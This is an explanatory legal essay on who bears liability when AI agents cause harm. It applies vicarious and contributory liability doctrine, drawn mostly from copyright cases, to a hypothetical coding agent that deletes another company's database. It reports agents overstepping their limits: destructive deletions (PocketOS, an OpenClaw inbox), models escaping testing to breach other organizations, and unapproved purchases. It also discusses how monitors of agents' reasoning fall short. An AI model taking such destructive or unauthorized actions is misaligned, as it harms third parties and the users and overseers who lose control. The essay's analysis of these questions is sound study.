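# Who should pay when an AI agent causes harm: dividing liability between model developers and users

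## Who takes part when an AI agent is deployed, and what can each of them control?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages, buying things or changing files. Most current agents rely on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate replies to the text it receives. An agent can book and pay for the cheapest flight, which a language model alone can only describe. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares language models to copilots and agents to autopilots.

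Whether an AI system only produces text or also takes actions matters for accident law. Riedl and Desai observe in *AI Agents and the Law* that the harm from a language model's mistakes is limited because a person has to interpret the output and act on it. An agent can act without that person. Its mistakes can also harm someone who never bought or used it, and a court then has to decide whether that person bears the loss or one of the businesses behind the agent pays.

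Those businesses fall into a few roles. A developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains and supplies the model. A deployer builds the model into an agent or service and runs it or offers it to others. A user gives the agent its tasks. The roles can overlap. A bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both deployer and user, and a developer that sells a finished agent is also its deployer. Most deployers reach the model through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model that stays on the developer's or a cloud company's computers. Deployers usually pay by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word.

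### One task, from instruction to deletion

Suppose a small firm uses a coding agent that a deployer has built on a developer's API. While doing a routine programming job for the firm, the agent deletes an outside company's database, which nobody told it to touch, and the company loses $50,000.

Something close to this happened on April 24, 2026 to PocketOS, a firm that supplies software to car-rental companies. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the firm's coding agent, Cursor, was running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the system. It misused a root API token, a credential with very wide powers, and erased the live database and its backups with a single command. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database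 and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS had chosen the agent and lost its own data, whereas the outside company in the $50,000 case had no part in choosing the agent and has no contract to sue on. That company has to rely on tort law, which governs wrongs between people whether or not they have an agreement.

The firm's instruction goes first to the deployer's software, which adds a system prompt (standing instructions from the deployer, such as to work only in the project folder) and a list of the tools the agent may use, such as a shell for running commands. The software then sends all of this to the model through the API. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the next steps. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs, in this case a shell command that would delete a database. The model runs nothing itself, so the deployer's program reads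 the request, runs the command with whatever credentials the program has, and sends the result back with the conversation so far. The model then requests another tool or stops. In a long job, this loop can repeat many times without a person reading any of it.

The firm, the deployer and the developer could each have prevented the deletion. The firm decides which passwords and tokens the agent can reach. The deployer chooses the tools and can make its program ask a person before it runs anything destructive. The developer can train the model to avoid such commands and can withhold a reply before it leaves the developer's computers. Anthropic also publishes ready-made definitions for common tools, including the shell, and has trained its models on thousands of successful runs with those definitions, so a developer has considerable influence over how an agent uses a shell, even when the shell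 is on someone else's machine.

The developer and the firm also know different things. The developer receives a tool's description and the results it returns, but never its code. It could see the delete command and have no way to tell whose database it was. The firm may well know, but it may not be watching. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos and went to bed. By morning, the agent had agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao writes that the human controls the "what" and the agent controls the "how". The $50,000 deletion falls entirely under the "how".

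### Monitoring, restricting and logging

Developers use three words for what they do about their customers' conduct, and each covers quite specific practices.

Monitoring means examining requests and replies for signs of forbidden use. The methods in OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* include classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, user reports and staff review. Developers designed much of this to catch deliberate misuse. The newest monitoring system in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, for instance, searches for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. An ordinary delete command issued during routine programming looks like neither, unless the credential it uses seems suspicious.

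Developers restrict the use of their models first through written rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit customers from using the company's services to destroy or breach another's system or property, or to automate high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* contains a similar ban on unauthorized access. It also requires users to ensure that the agents they build or deploy comply with the policy, including when those agents act through tools and connected systems. The policy defines "users" as anyone who submits inputs, so this requirement covers both the deployer of the coding agent and the small firm.

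A developer can enforce its rules by blocking an output as the model produces it, slowing a customer's access, or suspending or closing the account. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. This is good evidence that a developer can cut off customers in very large numbers, but weak evidence that it can catch one wrong command in time, because a ban follows detection and the figure covers many kinds of breach, including use from countries the company does not serve.

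By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or the protection of others requires it. These logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. Anthropic's *API and data retention* applies the 30-day rule to the company's most capable models, those in the Fable and Mythos lines, and allows the company to keep flagged exchanges for up to two years. These periods are short by the standards of litigation. If no classifier flagged the deletion and the outside company needed two months to trace it, the developer's copy would probably be gone, and the only record left would be whatever the deployer or the firm had kept. Yao wants courts to treat the log of the interaction as the main evidence of where an agent left its assigned task, so it matters who keeps that log.

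### Four ways of supplying the model

How much a developer can see and stop depends heavily on how it supplies the model.

| Arrangement | Who can see the action | Who can block it | Who holds the logs | Who earns money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API with records kept | Deployer; user, if the software shows each step; developer, as text | Deployer, before running the command; user, if asked; developer, by withholding the reply or closing the account | Deployer, and developer for about 30 days | Deployer from the user; developer by the token |
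| API with zero retention, or resale through a cloud company | Deployer and user; automated filters in passing | Deployer and user; automated filters, in real time | Deployer; sometimes the cloud company; developer keeps little or nothing | Deployer; developer by the token, directly or through the cloud company |
| Agent hosted by the developer | Developer; user | Developer, at each step; user | Developer, often until the customer deletes them | Developer |
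| Downloaded open weights | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model, if anyone | Deployer, or whoever rents out the computers; developer usually earns nothing from use |

Under zero data retention, the developer does not store prompts or replies after answering, but it can still see them while processing the request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated safety systems still check each interaction, but only one at a time, so they miss patterns spread over many sessions. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for these customers, so it may have a label marking an interaction as suspect without the text itself.

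When a cloud provider resells a model, the company that bills the customer may not be the one that holds the records. If a customer uses Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, the retained data stays in Amazon's cloud environment. If the customer uses Claude Platform on AWS instead, Anthropic handles the data itself.

These terms changed quickly during 2026. On June 9 Anthropic began to require 30-day retention for its Fable-class models, even from organizations that had zero-retention agreements. In August OpenAI announced a way to do without that requirement, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported, and in September Anthropic announced its own scheme. Both let the customer store the records on infrastructure it controls while automated systems search them for patterns across sessions. OpenAI receives only the category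 and severity of an alert. Anthropic's system sends its flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. A full log of the $50,000 deletion could then exist, but it would be held by a business with good reason to fear its contents.

When the developer hosts the agent, its computers run the loop and can also carry out the tool calls the model requests. Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them, except where customers host the service themselves. The developer has the most control in this arrangement, but it can still use its terms to pass responsibility to the customer. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded on September 30, 2026 that people who run OpenAI's autonomous agents, called Dots, must set limits on the agents, monitor them, and accept liability for the transactions the agents make on their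 behalf. These terms apply between OpenAI and its customer, and do not bind an outside company whose database an agent has deleted.

A developer has the least control when it releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer knowing, so the developer can influence its use only through the training, the documentation and the licence. Riedl and Desai point out that malicious users can choose models that never went through safety training, although they need the hardware and the skill to run them.

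An agent installed on a user's own computer may still rely on a model that runs elsewhere. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, runs locally, but software of this kind can send each request to a developer's API, and the developer then sees what it would see from any other customer. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li writes as an actuary about the difficulty of insuring such agents. After OpenClaw deleted the inbox of a director at Meta, it was not easy to work out exactly what the agent had done and why.

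### The vocabulary of liability

A victim cannot sue the agent. Li treats it as beyond serious dispute that AI agents are not legal persons anywhere and that the law attributes their actions to their owners. But it is unclear who the "owner" is when one business trained the model, another built the agent and a third gave it a job. After OpenAI and Anthropic models broke out of testing and breached other organizations in the summer of 2026, Stan (2026) concluded in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody could yet say who was liable. Li and Stan can both be right, because Li rules out the agent as a defendant and Stan asks which company is liable instead.

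Negligence, the most familiar route, is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. The small firm might have left a powerful token in a file the agent could read, or the deployer might have let its program run deletions without asking anyone. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, add two varieties from employment law: negligent hiring, which is choosing an agent without proper checks, and negligent supervision, which is failing to watch or control it.

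Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Product liability, which falls on the makers and sellers of defective products, is often strict. Gabison and Xian list faulty design, faulty manufacture and inadequate warning as the defects that American law recognizes. They note that courts sometimes judge a design by asking what safer alternative existed, which makes the test more like negligence. Software doesn't fit these rules neatly because it has features of both a product and a service.

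Under vicarious liability, one party is liable for another's wrong because of their relationship, even if it was not at fault itself. The standard example is respondeat superior, the rule that an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their work. Hiring an independent contractor does not ordinarily make the hirer liable in this way, and courts distinguish contractors from employees by looking at the contract and the control exercised. In other settings, courts have asked whether the defendant had the right and the practical ability to stop the wrongdoer (the control test) and whether it gained a direct financial benefit from the wrong (the benefit test). Contributory liability applies only to those who intentionally cause, encourage or equip another's wrong, and in the $50,000 case nobody intended any deletion.

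The remaining terms concern collecting the money. Suppose a court assigns 60 percent of the $50,000 loss to the small firm ($30,000), 30 percent to the deployer ($15,000) and 10 percent to the developer ($5,000), but the firm has only $5,000. The firm is then largely judgment-proof, meaning too poor or too hard to reach to pay what a court awards. If each defendant owes only its own share, the outside company collects $25,000 and bears the other $25,000. Under joint and several liability, which American states apply to differing degrees, the company can demand the full $50,000 from any one of the three. If the developer pays it all, it can recover $15,000 from the deployer and $5,000 from the firm, which leaves it bearing $30,000, six times its share.

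An indemnity, a contract term in which one party promises to bear another's liability, can change how the businesses divide these sums. The firm might have agreed, in click-through terms, to cover everything the deployer has to pay. That promise doesn't reduce the outside company's claim, and if the firm has only $5,000, the deployer can recover no more than that from it.

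## Where do the control and financial-benefit tests come from?

Both tests grew out of respondeat superior, the employer's liability for its employees' wrongs. The employer is liable even if it chose its employees well and told them to be careful. If a courier company's driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the company pays, even if it has a written rule against running red lights.

Lawyers call the driver an "agent", which in this branch of law means a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. The word had this meaning long before anyone applied it to software. The American Law Institute, a private body, publishes summaries of the common law that courts often follow. Section 7.07 of its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) gives the modern rule that an employee is an agent whose principal controls, or has the right to control, the "manner and means" of the work. A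 courier company with that right is therefore an employer even if it never checks on its drivers.

The wrong must also fall within the scope of employment. Under section 7.07, an act is within the scope if the employee is doing assigned work or anything else subject to the employer's control. It is outside the scope if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The driver is within the scope if he hits a cyclist between two deliveries, but probably outside it if he does so after taking the van to the coast for a weekend. The English judge James Parke, in *Joel v Morison* (1834), called such a trip "a frolic of his own".

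Independent contractors are the main exception, because someone who hires a contractor buys a result and leaves the method to the contractor. The hirer can still be liable for inherently dangerous work, for duties the law does not allow the hirer to delegate, and for choosing the contractor carelessly. Section 220 of the Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958) lists ten factors for telling employees from contractors. The most important is how much control the agreement gives the hirer over the details of the work. Courts also look at whether the worker has a distinct trade, whether people in that trade usually work unsupervised, how much skill the job needs, who supplies the tools and the workplace, how long the job lasts, and whether the pay is by time or by the job. The last three factors are whether the work is part of the hirer's regular business, what relationship the two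 sides thought they were creating, and whether the hirer is in business.

None of the ten factors concerns whether the hirer made money from the wrong. The courier company pays for the collision even though it gains nothing from it. Judges have often defended the rule by arguing that whoever takes the profits of a business should also bear the losses it causes, but that argument concerns the profits of the business as a whole. The narrower test of whether the defendant profited from the wrong itself came from cases about music.

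### Dance halls, record counters and a flea market

In the early twentieth century, dance halls hired bands that played copyrighted songs without permission. The bandleader was often an independent contractor, so the hall could argue that respondeat superior did not apply. That argument failed in the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit in *Dreamland Ball Room v. Shapiro, Bernstein & Co.* (1929). The owners of the hall had hired an orchestra leader to supply music on certain nights. The court made them pay damages even though, according to a law review note on the case, *Agency-Liability for Infringement of Copyright by Independent Contractor*, they had no say in choosing the musicians, no control over them and no right to decide what they played.

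Courts were more lenient with landlords than with dance-hall owners. Judge Schroeder explained in *Fonovisa Inc. v. Cherry Auction Inc.* (1996) that, in the older cases, a landlord was not liable for a tenant's infringing sales if the landlord did not know of them and exercised no control over the premises. Croft (1964), in *Copyrights-Liability of Store Owner for Sale of Infringing Phonograph Records by Concessionaire*, adds that these landlords charged a fixed rent and gained nothing from the infringement. In Schroeder's account, dance-hall owners could control the premises and earned money directly from an audience that paid to hear the music. This account fits *Dreamland* only if control over the building is enough, because the owners had no control over the orchestra. Croft reads the dance-hall cases as imposing liability whether or not the owner controlled the choice of songs. Financial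 benefit seems to have mattered most in these early cases, and control became a firm requirement later.

The turning point was *Shapiro, Bernstein & Co. v. H. L. Green Co.* (1963). Green, a chain store, had licensed another company, Jalen, to run the record departments in 23 of its stores. Jalen ordered and paid for the records, some of which were unlicensed copies, and employed the sales staff. According to Croft, Jalen's employees had to follow Green's rules, and Green could dismiss any of them for improper conduct. Green collected all the takings and kept 10 to 12 percent of sales, including sales of the unlicensed copies. Customers did not know that anyone but Green was selling to them.

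The trial judge had dismissed the claim against Green, partly because Green did not know that the records were unlicensed. The Second Circuit reversed, reasoning that liability was neither harsh nor unfair because Green had the power to stop Jalen and took a share of each sale. Croft stresses that the share was a percentage, and that a fixed rent would have made the case more like the landlord cases.

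Croft also gives practical reasons for the result. A store can ask where its records come from, and it can protect itself through insurance or, as Green did with Jalen, an indemnity. Record pirates were often small, hard to trace and unable to pay a judgment, so holding the store liable gave the copyright owner someone who could pay. These reasons have little to do with music and would apply equally well to a store whose licensee sold dangerous heaters.

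Eight years later, the Second Circuit turned the result into a general formula in *Gershwin Publishing Corporation v. Columbia Artists Management, Inc.* (1971). Judge Anderson wrote that someone who is not an employer can be vicariously liable if they have "the right and ability to supervise the infringing activity" and a direct financial stake in it. The defendant, CAMI, managed concert musicians and set up local associations to sponsor concerts in towns too small for a commercial promoter. It booked about 3,000 such concerts a year. At one of them, in Port Washington in January 1965, CAMI's artists performed "Bess, You Is My Woman Now" without a licence.

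CAMI had no formal power over the association or the artists. But its staff had helped to create the association, drafted its budget, guided its choice of performers and sold it printed programmes listing the songs. CAMI had deliberately made no effort to obtain licences. Anderson concluded that the association depended on CAMI for direction, and that CAMI was therefore in a position to police the infringement. CAMI also had a financial interest, because it took up to 25 percent of an artist's fee and, if it managed the artist, 15 percent of the rest. On a $1,000 fee, that could come to $362.50. After *Gershwin*, courts could find control based on practical influence, even without a contractual right to it.

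*Fonovisa* loosened the benefit test. Cherry Auction ran a swap meet, or flea market, in Fresno, California, and rented booths to vendors by the day. In 1991 the sheriff's department raided it and seized more than 38,000 counterfeit recordings, and the next year the sheriff wrote to Cherry Auction that the sales were continuing. Cherry Auction easily met the control test because it patrolled the grounds and could exclude any vendor at any time for any reason.

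Financial benefit was harder to establish because Cherry Auction took no commission. Its lawyers argued that only a commission on the infringing sales, like Green's, could count as a direct benefit. Schroeder disagreed, holding that it was enough that the counterfeits were a "draw" for customers, who came for cheap pirated music and paid Cherry Auction for admission, parking and food. The Ninth Circuit was ruling on a motion to dismiss, however, so it had to accept Fonovisa's allegations as true and did not find that the crowds had actually come for the counterfeits.

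In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios v. Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software, the Supreme Court gave its own short version of the test for vicarious liability. The defendant must have "a right and ability to supervise the direct infringer" and must profit directly from the infringement, but need not know about the particular infringement. The Congressional Research Service, in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, quotes another phrase from the opinion, which requires the defendant to be "declining to exercise a right to stop or limit" the infringement. The Court ruled against the software companies because they had encouraged piracy, so it never applied the vicarious liability test to the facts. *Grokster* therefore does little to settle the disputes left by older cases, such as whether influence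 without a legal right amounts to control.

### Contributory liability after *Cox v. Sony*

*Gershwin* also supplied the usual wording for contributory liability. Anderson wrote that anyone who knows of an infringement and "induces, causes or materially contributes to" it may be liable as a contributory infringer. Lower courts used this standard for more than fifty years. Under it, a supplier that kept serving a customer it knew was infringing ran a real risk of liability. The Supreme Court removed most of that risk on March 25, 2026, in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

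Cox sells internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Sony Music and other record companies hired MarkMonitor, whose software traces illegal uploads and downloads to particular internet addresses. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices. Cox sent a warning after the second notice about an account, suspended service after further notices until the subscriber responded, and treated 13 notices as grounds for ending service. It ended service for only 32 subscribers because of infringement, but cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox argued in its brief that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98 percent of the infringement identified.

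A jury found Cox liable for both vicarious and contributory infringement and awarded $1 billion for 10,017 works, just under $100,000 each. The Fourth Circuit overturned the vicarious finding because Cox's flat monthly fee gave it no direct profit from infringement, but upheld the contributory one. The Supreme Court then reversed the contributory finding too, without a dissent.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that contributory liability requires intent, which a copyright owner can prove in only two ways. The owner can show that the provider actively encouraged infringement, as the companies in *Grokster* did by promoting their software as a tool for piracy, or that the provider tailored its service to infringement, meaning the service has no substantial lawful use. A challenge of the second kind to the Betamax video recorder failed in 1984 because people could use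 it to record a programme and watch it later. Internet access passes this test far more easily. Cox had also discouraged infringement by sending warnings and closing a few accounts.

On this reasoning, knowing that a customer infringes and failing to act does not amount to intent. Thomas relied on a line of cases going back to 1911, in which the Court had refused to hold sellers liable merely for knowing, with indifference, what buyers would do. He added that Congress usually creates liability for other people's wrongs expressly, so the Court was "loath to expand" the few forms its copyright cases had recognized.

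The record companies also pointed to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which protects providers from some liability if they have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. They argued that this protection would be pointless if providers faced no liability for serving repeat infringers. Thomas answered that the Act creates defences but no new liability.

Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the majority seems to have rejected the old standard of knowledge plus material contribution. If so, one part of *Fonovisa* is now hard to defend. Schroeder had held that Cherry Auction could face contributory as well as vicarious liability, and considered it enough for contributory liability that an operator provided the site and facilities for infringement it knew about. The Congressional Research Service expects the Supreme Court's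 ruling to make it harder to win suits against AI companies and online marketplaces over their users' infringement.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with the majority's two-way rule. She would have kept open other common-law theories, in particular aiding and abetting, which is liability for knowingly helping another person's wrong in order to make it succeed. She relied mainly on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the family of a person killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook, alleging that the platforms had hosted and recommended the group's content and done too little to remove it. The Court rejected the claim because the platforms had given that content no special treatment and their link to the attack was remote, so they had not "consciously and culpably"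 taken part in it.

Sotomayor argued that sufficiently specific knowledge can still prove intent. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, may be liable for the shooting even without wanting it to happen. Cox's knowledge was much vaguer, because a notice identified only a connection, and the infringer might have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Sotomayor compared Cox to the gun makers in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), who sold through middlemen and knew that some dealers supplied Mexican cartels. Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the gun makers knew which dealers were responsible.

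She also objected that the majority's rule protects providers even when their knowledge is specific. Under the rule, a provider can sell a connection without risking liability to a customer who says a rival provider cut him off because of years of piracy.

The disagreement matters more for a model developer than it did for Cox, because a developer that receives the text of every request from an identified account can know quite precisely what a customer is doing. On Sotomayor's view, a developer that kept serving a customer it knew to be infringing could be liable. On Thomas's view, it would be liable only if it had encouraged the infringement or sold a service with no substantial use besides infringement. Thomas's view is the law for copyright, but other wrongs still fall under the general rule on aiding and abetting, where *Taamneh* leaves some room for Sotomayor's argument.

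*Cox* did not change the two-part test for vicarious liability. Sony had asked the Supreme Court to review the Fourth Circuit's vicarious liability ruling, but the Court declined, which does not mean it approved or disapproved of the ruling. Copyright owners now have a stronger reason to plead vicarious liability, since it requires neither knowledge nor intent.

### Which wrongs can the tests reach?

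Respondeat superior covers almost every kind of tort, from careless driving to some assaults, as long as an employee commits it within the scope of the job. The two-part test covers copyright infringement, and courts have been reluctant to extend it. Even trademark law, the field closest to copyright, has a narrower rule. *Hard Rock Cafe v. Concession Services* (1992) also concerned a flea market with counterfeit goods, but the Seventh Circuit refused to apply the copyright test to vicarious trademark liability. It required something close to a partnership between the market and the seller.

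Ordinary tort law requires an agency relationship for vicarious liability, which takes both control and the consent of both sides that one will act on the other's behalf. In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), an interracial couple alleged that a real-estate salesman had stopped them from buying a house because of race. They sued the salesman, his company and David Meyer, the company's president and only shareholder. The Ninth Circuit thought that Meyer's right to control the salesman could make him liable. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the Fair Housing Act follows ordinary vicarious liability rules. Under those rules, the company is liable for its salesman's wrongdoing, but an owner or officer is not liable merely because he could have supervised the salesman.

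Consent is a serious obstacle for the outside company that lost $50,000 when a coding agent deleted its database. Even if the company could prove that the developer was able to stop the agent and earned money from the deletion, it would only have satisfied the copyright test, and the deletion was not copyright infringement. Under *Meyer*, it would also have to show that someone was acting on the developer's behalf, but the small firm that deployed the agent was buying the developer's model to run its own business. The small firm is more exposed to liability than the developer because the agent was doing the firm's work.

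The copyright test can apply directly to some harms that agents cause. If a user asks an agent to make a promotional video and the agent copies a protected song into it, the song's owner can sue the deployer and the developer under the two-part test. But the more typical agent accidents, such as deleted databases, unauthorized purchases and leaked personal data, fall outside copyright.

Tort law does have a rule for people who host wrongdoers. Schroeder quotes it from *Hard Rock Cafe*, which took it from section 877 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1979): a business is responsible for the torts of those it allows on its premises if it knows, or has reason to know, that they are acting or will act wrongfully. The section also covers people who let others use their equipment, which is a closer match for an API, but the same knowledge requirement applies. A swap meet that has received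 a letter from the sheriff meets that requirement, while a developer would rarely have reason to expect a single mistaken deletion during routine programming.

A court could extend the two-part test to other torts. The Supreme Court wrote in the Betamax case that vicarious liability is "imposed in virtually all areas of the law". The Second Circuit went beyond respondeat superior in *H. L. Green* because the existing categories let a business profit from a wrong it could have stopped, and Croft's reasons for approving the result are not specific to records. *Cox* and *Meyer* do not prevent an extension, because both interpret federal statutes, while most accidents caused by AI agents would come under state tort law, which state courts develop. Still, the refusal to extend the test in *Hard Rock Cafe* suggests that a judge would want a better reason than giving plaintiffs another solvent defendant.

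Extending the tests to AI developers would also raise a problem that copyright law largely avoids. Vicarious liability requires that someone else has committed a wrong. Copyright infringement requires no fault, so a court can easily find a direct infringer, such as a band, a record seller or a market vendor. Negligence, however, requires carelessness, so if the small firm and the deployer both took reasonable care and the coding agent still deleted the database, no person has committed a wrong for which the developer could be vicariously liable. The court would first have to decide that an act by software counts as a legal wrong if it would have been careless for a human programmer to do the same.

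## Can a model developer supervise what an agent built on its model does?

If a court overcomes the obstacles in ordinary tort law and treats a coding agent's careless deletion as a wrong for which someone else can be vicariously liable, it must then decide who controlled the agent. A model developer has the right to cut a customer off, because its terms let it suspend or close accounts. It is much less clear that the developer can foresee and prevent a particular harmful act. Judges faced the same gap between legal right and practical power in early online copyright disputes.

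### Closing an account and stopping an act

Napster ran a service that let people copy songs from one another's computers. The songs never passed through Napster's servers, which held only a searchable index of file names. In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the Ninth Circuit considered whether the record companies would probably succeed in proving that Napster could supervise its users. The court counted as evidence of control a statement on Napster's website reserving the right to refuse service or close accounts for any reason. It added that a company with such a right must exercise it "to its fullest extent" to escape vicarious liability.

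They also set a limit on that duty that the trial judge had overlooked. Napster's power to police was "cabined by the system's current architecture". Its software checked that a file was a properly formatted MP3 but did not read the contents, so Napster had no duty to inspect the music itself. It did have to police its index of file names. Users chose the names and sometimes misspelled them, but the names had to resemble the songs for other users to find them.

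Six years later, the Ninth Circuit decided two cases brought by Perfect 10, a publisher of nude photographs that other websites had copied. *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Amazon* (2007) mainly concerned Google, which showed the copies in its search results and placed advertisements on some of those sites. Google reserved the right to stop advertising on any site that infringed copyright. The judges held that this right did not give Google control over the infringement, because a site could go on copying photographs after Google had dropped it.

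The Ninth Circuit's *Perfect 10 v. Visa International* (2007) extended this reasoning to payment. The card networks' rules barred member banks from serving merchants engaged in certain illegal activities, and required the banks to investigate suspected merchants and end their participation. Perfect 10 had told the networks which sites were infringing. Because the case was at an early stage, the court accepted that the networks knew of the infringement, that they could have stopped processing the payments, and that some sites would have complied for fear of losing card payments. Perfect 10 still lost, because "the mere ability to withdraw a financial carrot does not create the stick" that vicarious liability requires.

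The judges distinguished the card networks from Napster because Napster could take away a user's tools for finding and copying songs, whereas the networks could only take away one of a website's ways of being paid. The networks' systems neither stored nor transmitted the photographs. A dissenting judge thought that payment was an essential step in the infringement. Goldman (2007), in *Credit Card Providers Aren’t Liable for Third Party Infringement*, thought that the court had generally reached the right results in Perfect 10's appeals but was struggling to define the boundaries of online liability.

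A developer that supplies its model through an API is closer to Napster than to Visa. The developer's own computers produced the text of the delete command in the $50,000 case, and withholding that reply would have stopped the command. The deletion took place on somebody else's server, but that doesn't help the developer much, since Napster's users also copied songs between their own machines. The developer could argue that a deployer it cuts off can switch to a rival's model, just as a website dropped by Google can find other advertisers. But Napster's users could also find other file-sharing programs, and the Ninth Circuit considered only whether Napster could police its own service.

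The limit in *Napster* is more useful to the developer. The developer's filters can read every request, which gives it far more information than Napster had, but a request may not contain the fact that matters. Napster's file names had to describe the songs, whereas a command that names a database "prod-2" may not show whether the database belongs to the small firm or to the outside company.

A duty to police such commands as strictly as possible would also stop a lot of ordinary work. Suppose agents issue a million delete commands a day through one developer's API, and 100 of them would destroy something they should not. A filter that catches 90 percent of the bad commands and wrongly stops 1 percent of the good ones would block 90 bad commands and 9,999 good ones. Fewer than 1 percent of the blocked commands would have done harm. The deployer could settle most of these cases by asking someone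 at the firm which database is which.

### What one request shows the developer

An ordinary API call is stateless, so the model receives only what the deployer's software sends in that call. The developer therefore sees the task as that software presents it. The software may have shortened the history to save tokens, or left out a conversation in which someone at the firm warned that a server belonged to another company.

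The developer also never receives a tool's code. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool, which reaches the model as a name, a one-line description and a list of inputs. If a deployer carelessly wrote a tool called "clean_workspace" that wiped every database it could reach, the developer would see a harmless name and a short description.

The developer also cannot see what happens between calls, such as whether the deployer's program asked a person for approval or whether the command ran before the next request arrived. After the last command in a job, there may be no next request. The deployer can also split a job between models from several developers, so that each developer receives only its own part. OpenClaw, the open-source agent mentioned earlier, lets users choose the model and can run any command that a person could type into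 the computer's terminal.

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act. Outsiders may not have access to it, but Kolt notes that developers can read it. In the deletion case, it might show that the model had detected another company's name on the server. Desai and Riedl accept that this reasoning can help a person find an error, but warn that it is not guaranteed to reflect how the model produced its text or its tool calls. They add that predicting a model's behaviour by inspecting its billions or trillions of parameters is difficult, if not impossible.

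Even faithful reasoning might be too long for anyone to read in time. Kolt cites a warning that agents can produce thousands of words for each action. Developers can use other AI systems to read the reasoning, but Kolt points out that these have the same weaknesses as the agents they monitor. This evidence suggests that a developer that has kept records can more easily reconstruct a harmful act afterward than recognize one before it happens.

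### How much the agent does alone

Gabison and Xian place agents on a spectrum of autonomy, from simple programs that call a tool to general agents that plan, check and carry out their own work. The important difference for the control test is who can still intervene between the model's reply and its effect on the world.

| How the agent works | Example | Who can stop one act after the model has replied |
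|---|---|---|
| It proposes a step for a person to take | A programmer copies a suggested command into the shell | The programmer |
| It acts, but asks before important steps | A shopping agent asks before it pays | The user, if the agent does ask |
| It acts unattended within set permissions | A coding agent runs overnight | The deployer's program, or the service that receives the command |
| It gives parts of the job to other agents | A lead agent starts several helpers | The same, if the program checks the helpers too |

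A system can move from one row to the next without its user noticing. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that worked through a web browser, was supposed to ask before any significant or irreversible action. Desai and Riedl report that it bought a journalist a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without asking. A user who relies on being asked for approval has less control than the product's description implies.

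Users also lose control as agents get faster. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and no one watching a screen could reasonably be expected to read the command, understand it and intervene in that time. Kolt adds that relying on people to check systems built to outperform them is somewhat circular. Gabison and Xian expect users to find helper agents harder to monitor than the lead agent, because users deal directly only with the lead agent.

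When an agent is autonomous, the user therefore exercises control earlier. By the time the small firm's agent is running unattended, the firm has already made the important decisions about which access tokens the agent can reach and whether deletions need approval. The law of agency can accommodate this, because the right to control the work is enough.

### Franchises

A fast-food chain that licenses its name to independent owners is in a position much like a model developer's. It writes detailed standards, inspects the restaurants and can end the licence, but other people run them day to day. American courts have had to decide when such control makes the chain liable for what happens in a restaurant.

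In *Kerl v. Dennis Rasmussen, Inc.* (2004), an employee of an Arby's restaurant in Wisconsin, who was on work release from jail, left his shift without permission. He shot his former girlfriend and her fiancé nearby, killing the fiancé, and then killed himself. The plaintiffs claimed that the restaurant's owner had supervised him carelessly and that Arby's was liable for the owner's carelessness. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the claim against Arby's. It held that a franchisor is vicariously liable only if it controls, or has the right to control, the daily operation of the specific part of the business that caused the harm. Arby's required its licensees to supervise their staff properly and could end the licence if they did not, but it did not supervise the staff itself.

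The franchise agreement in *Kerl* is very close to a developer's usage policy. Anthropic requires customers to ensure their agents follow its rules and can close the accounts of those who do not. Under *Kerl*, neither the rules nor the power to close accounts would amount to control of a customer's agent.

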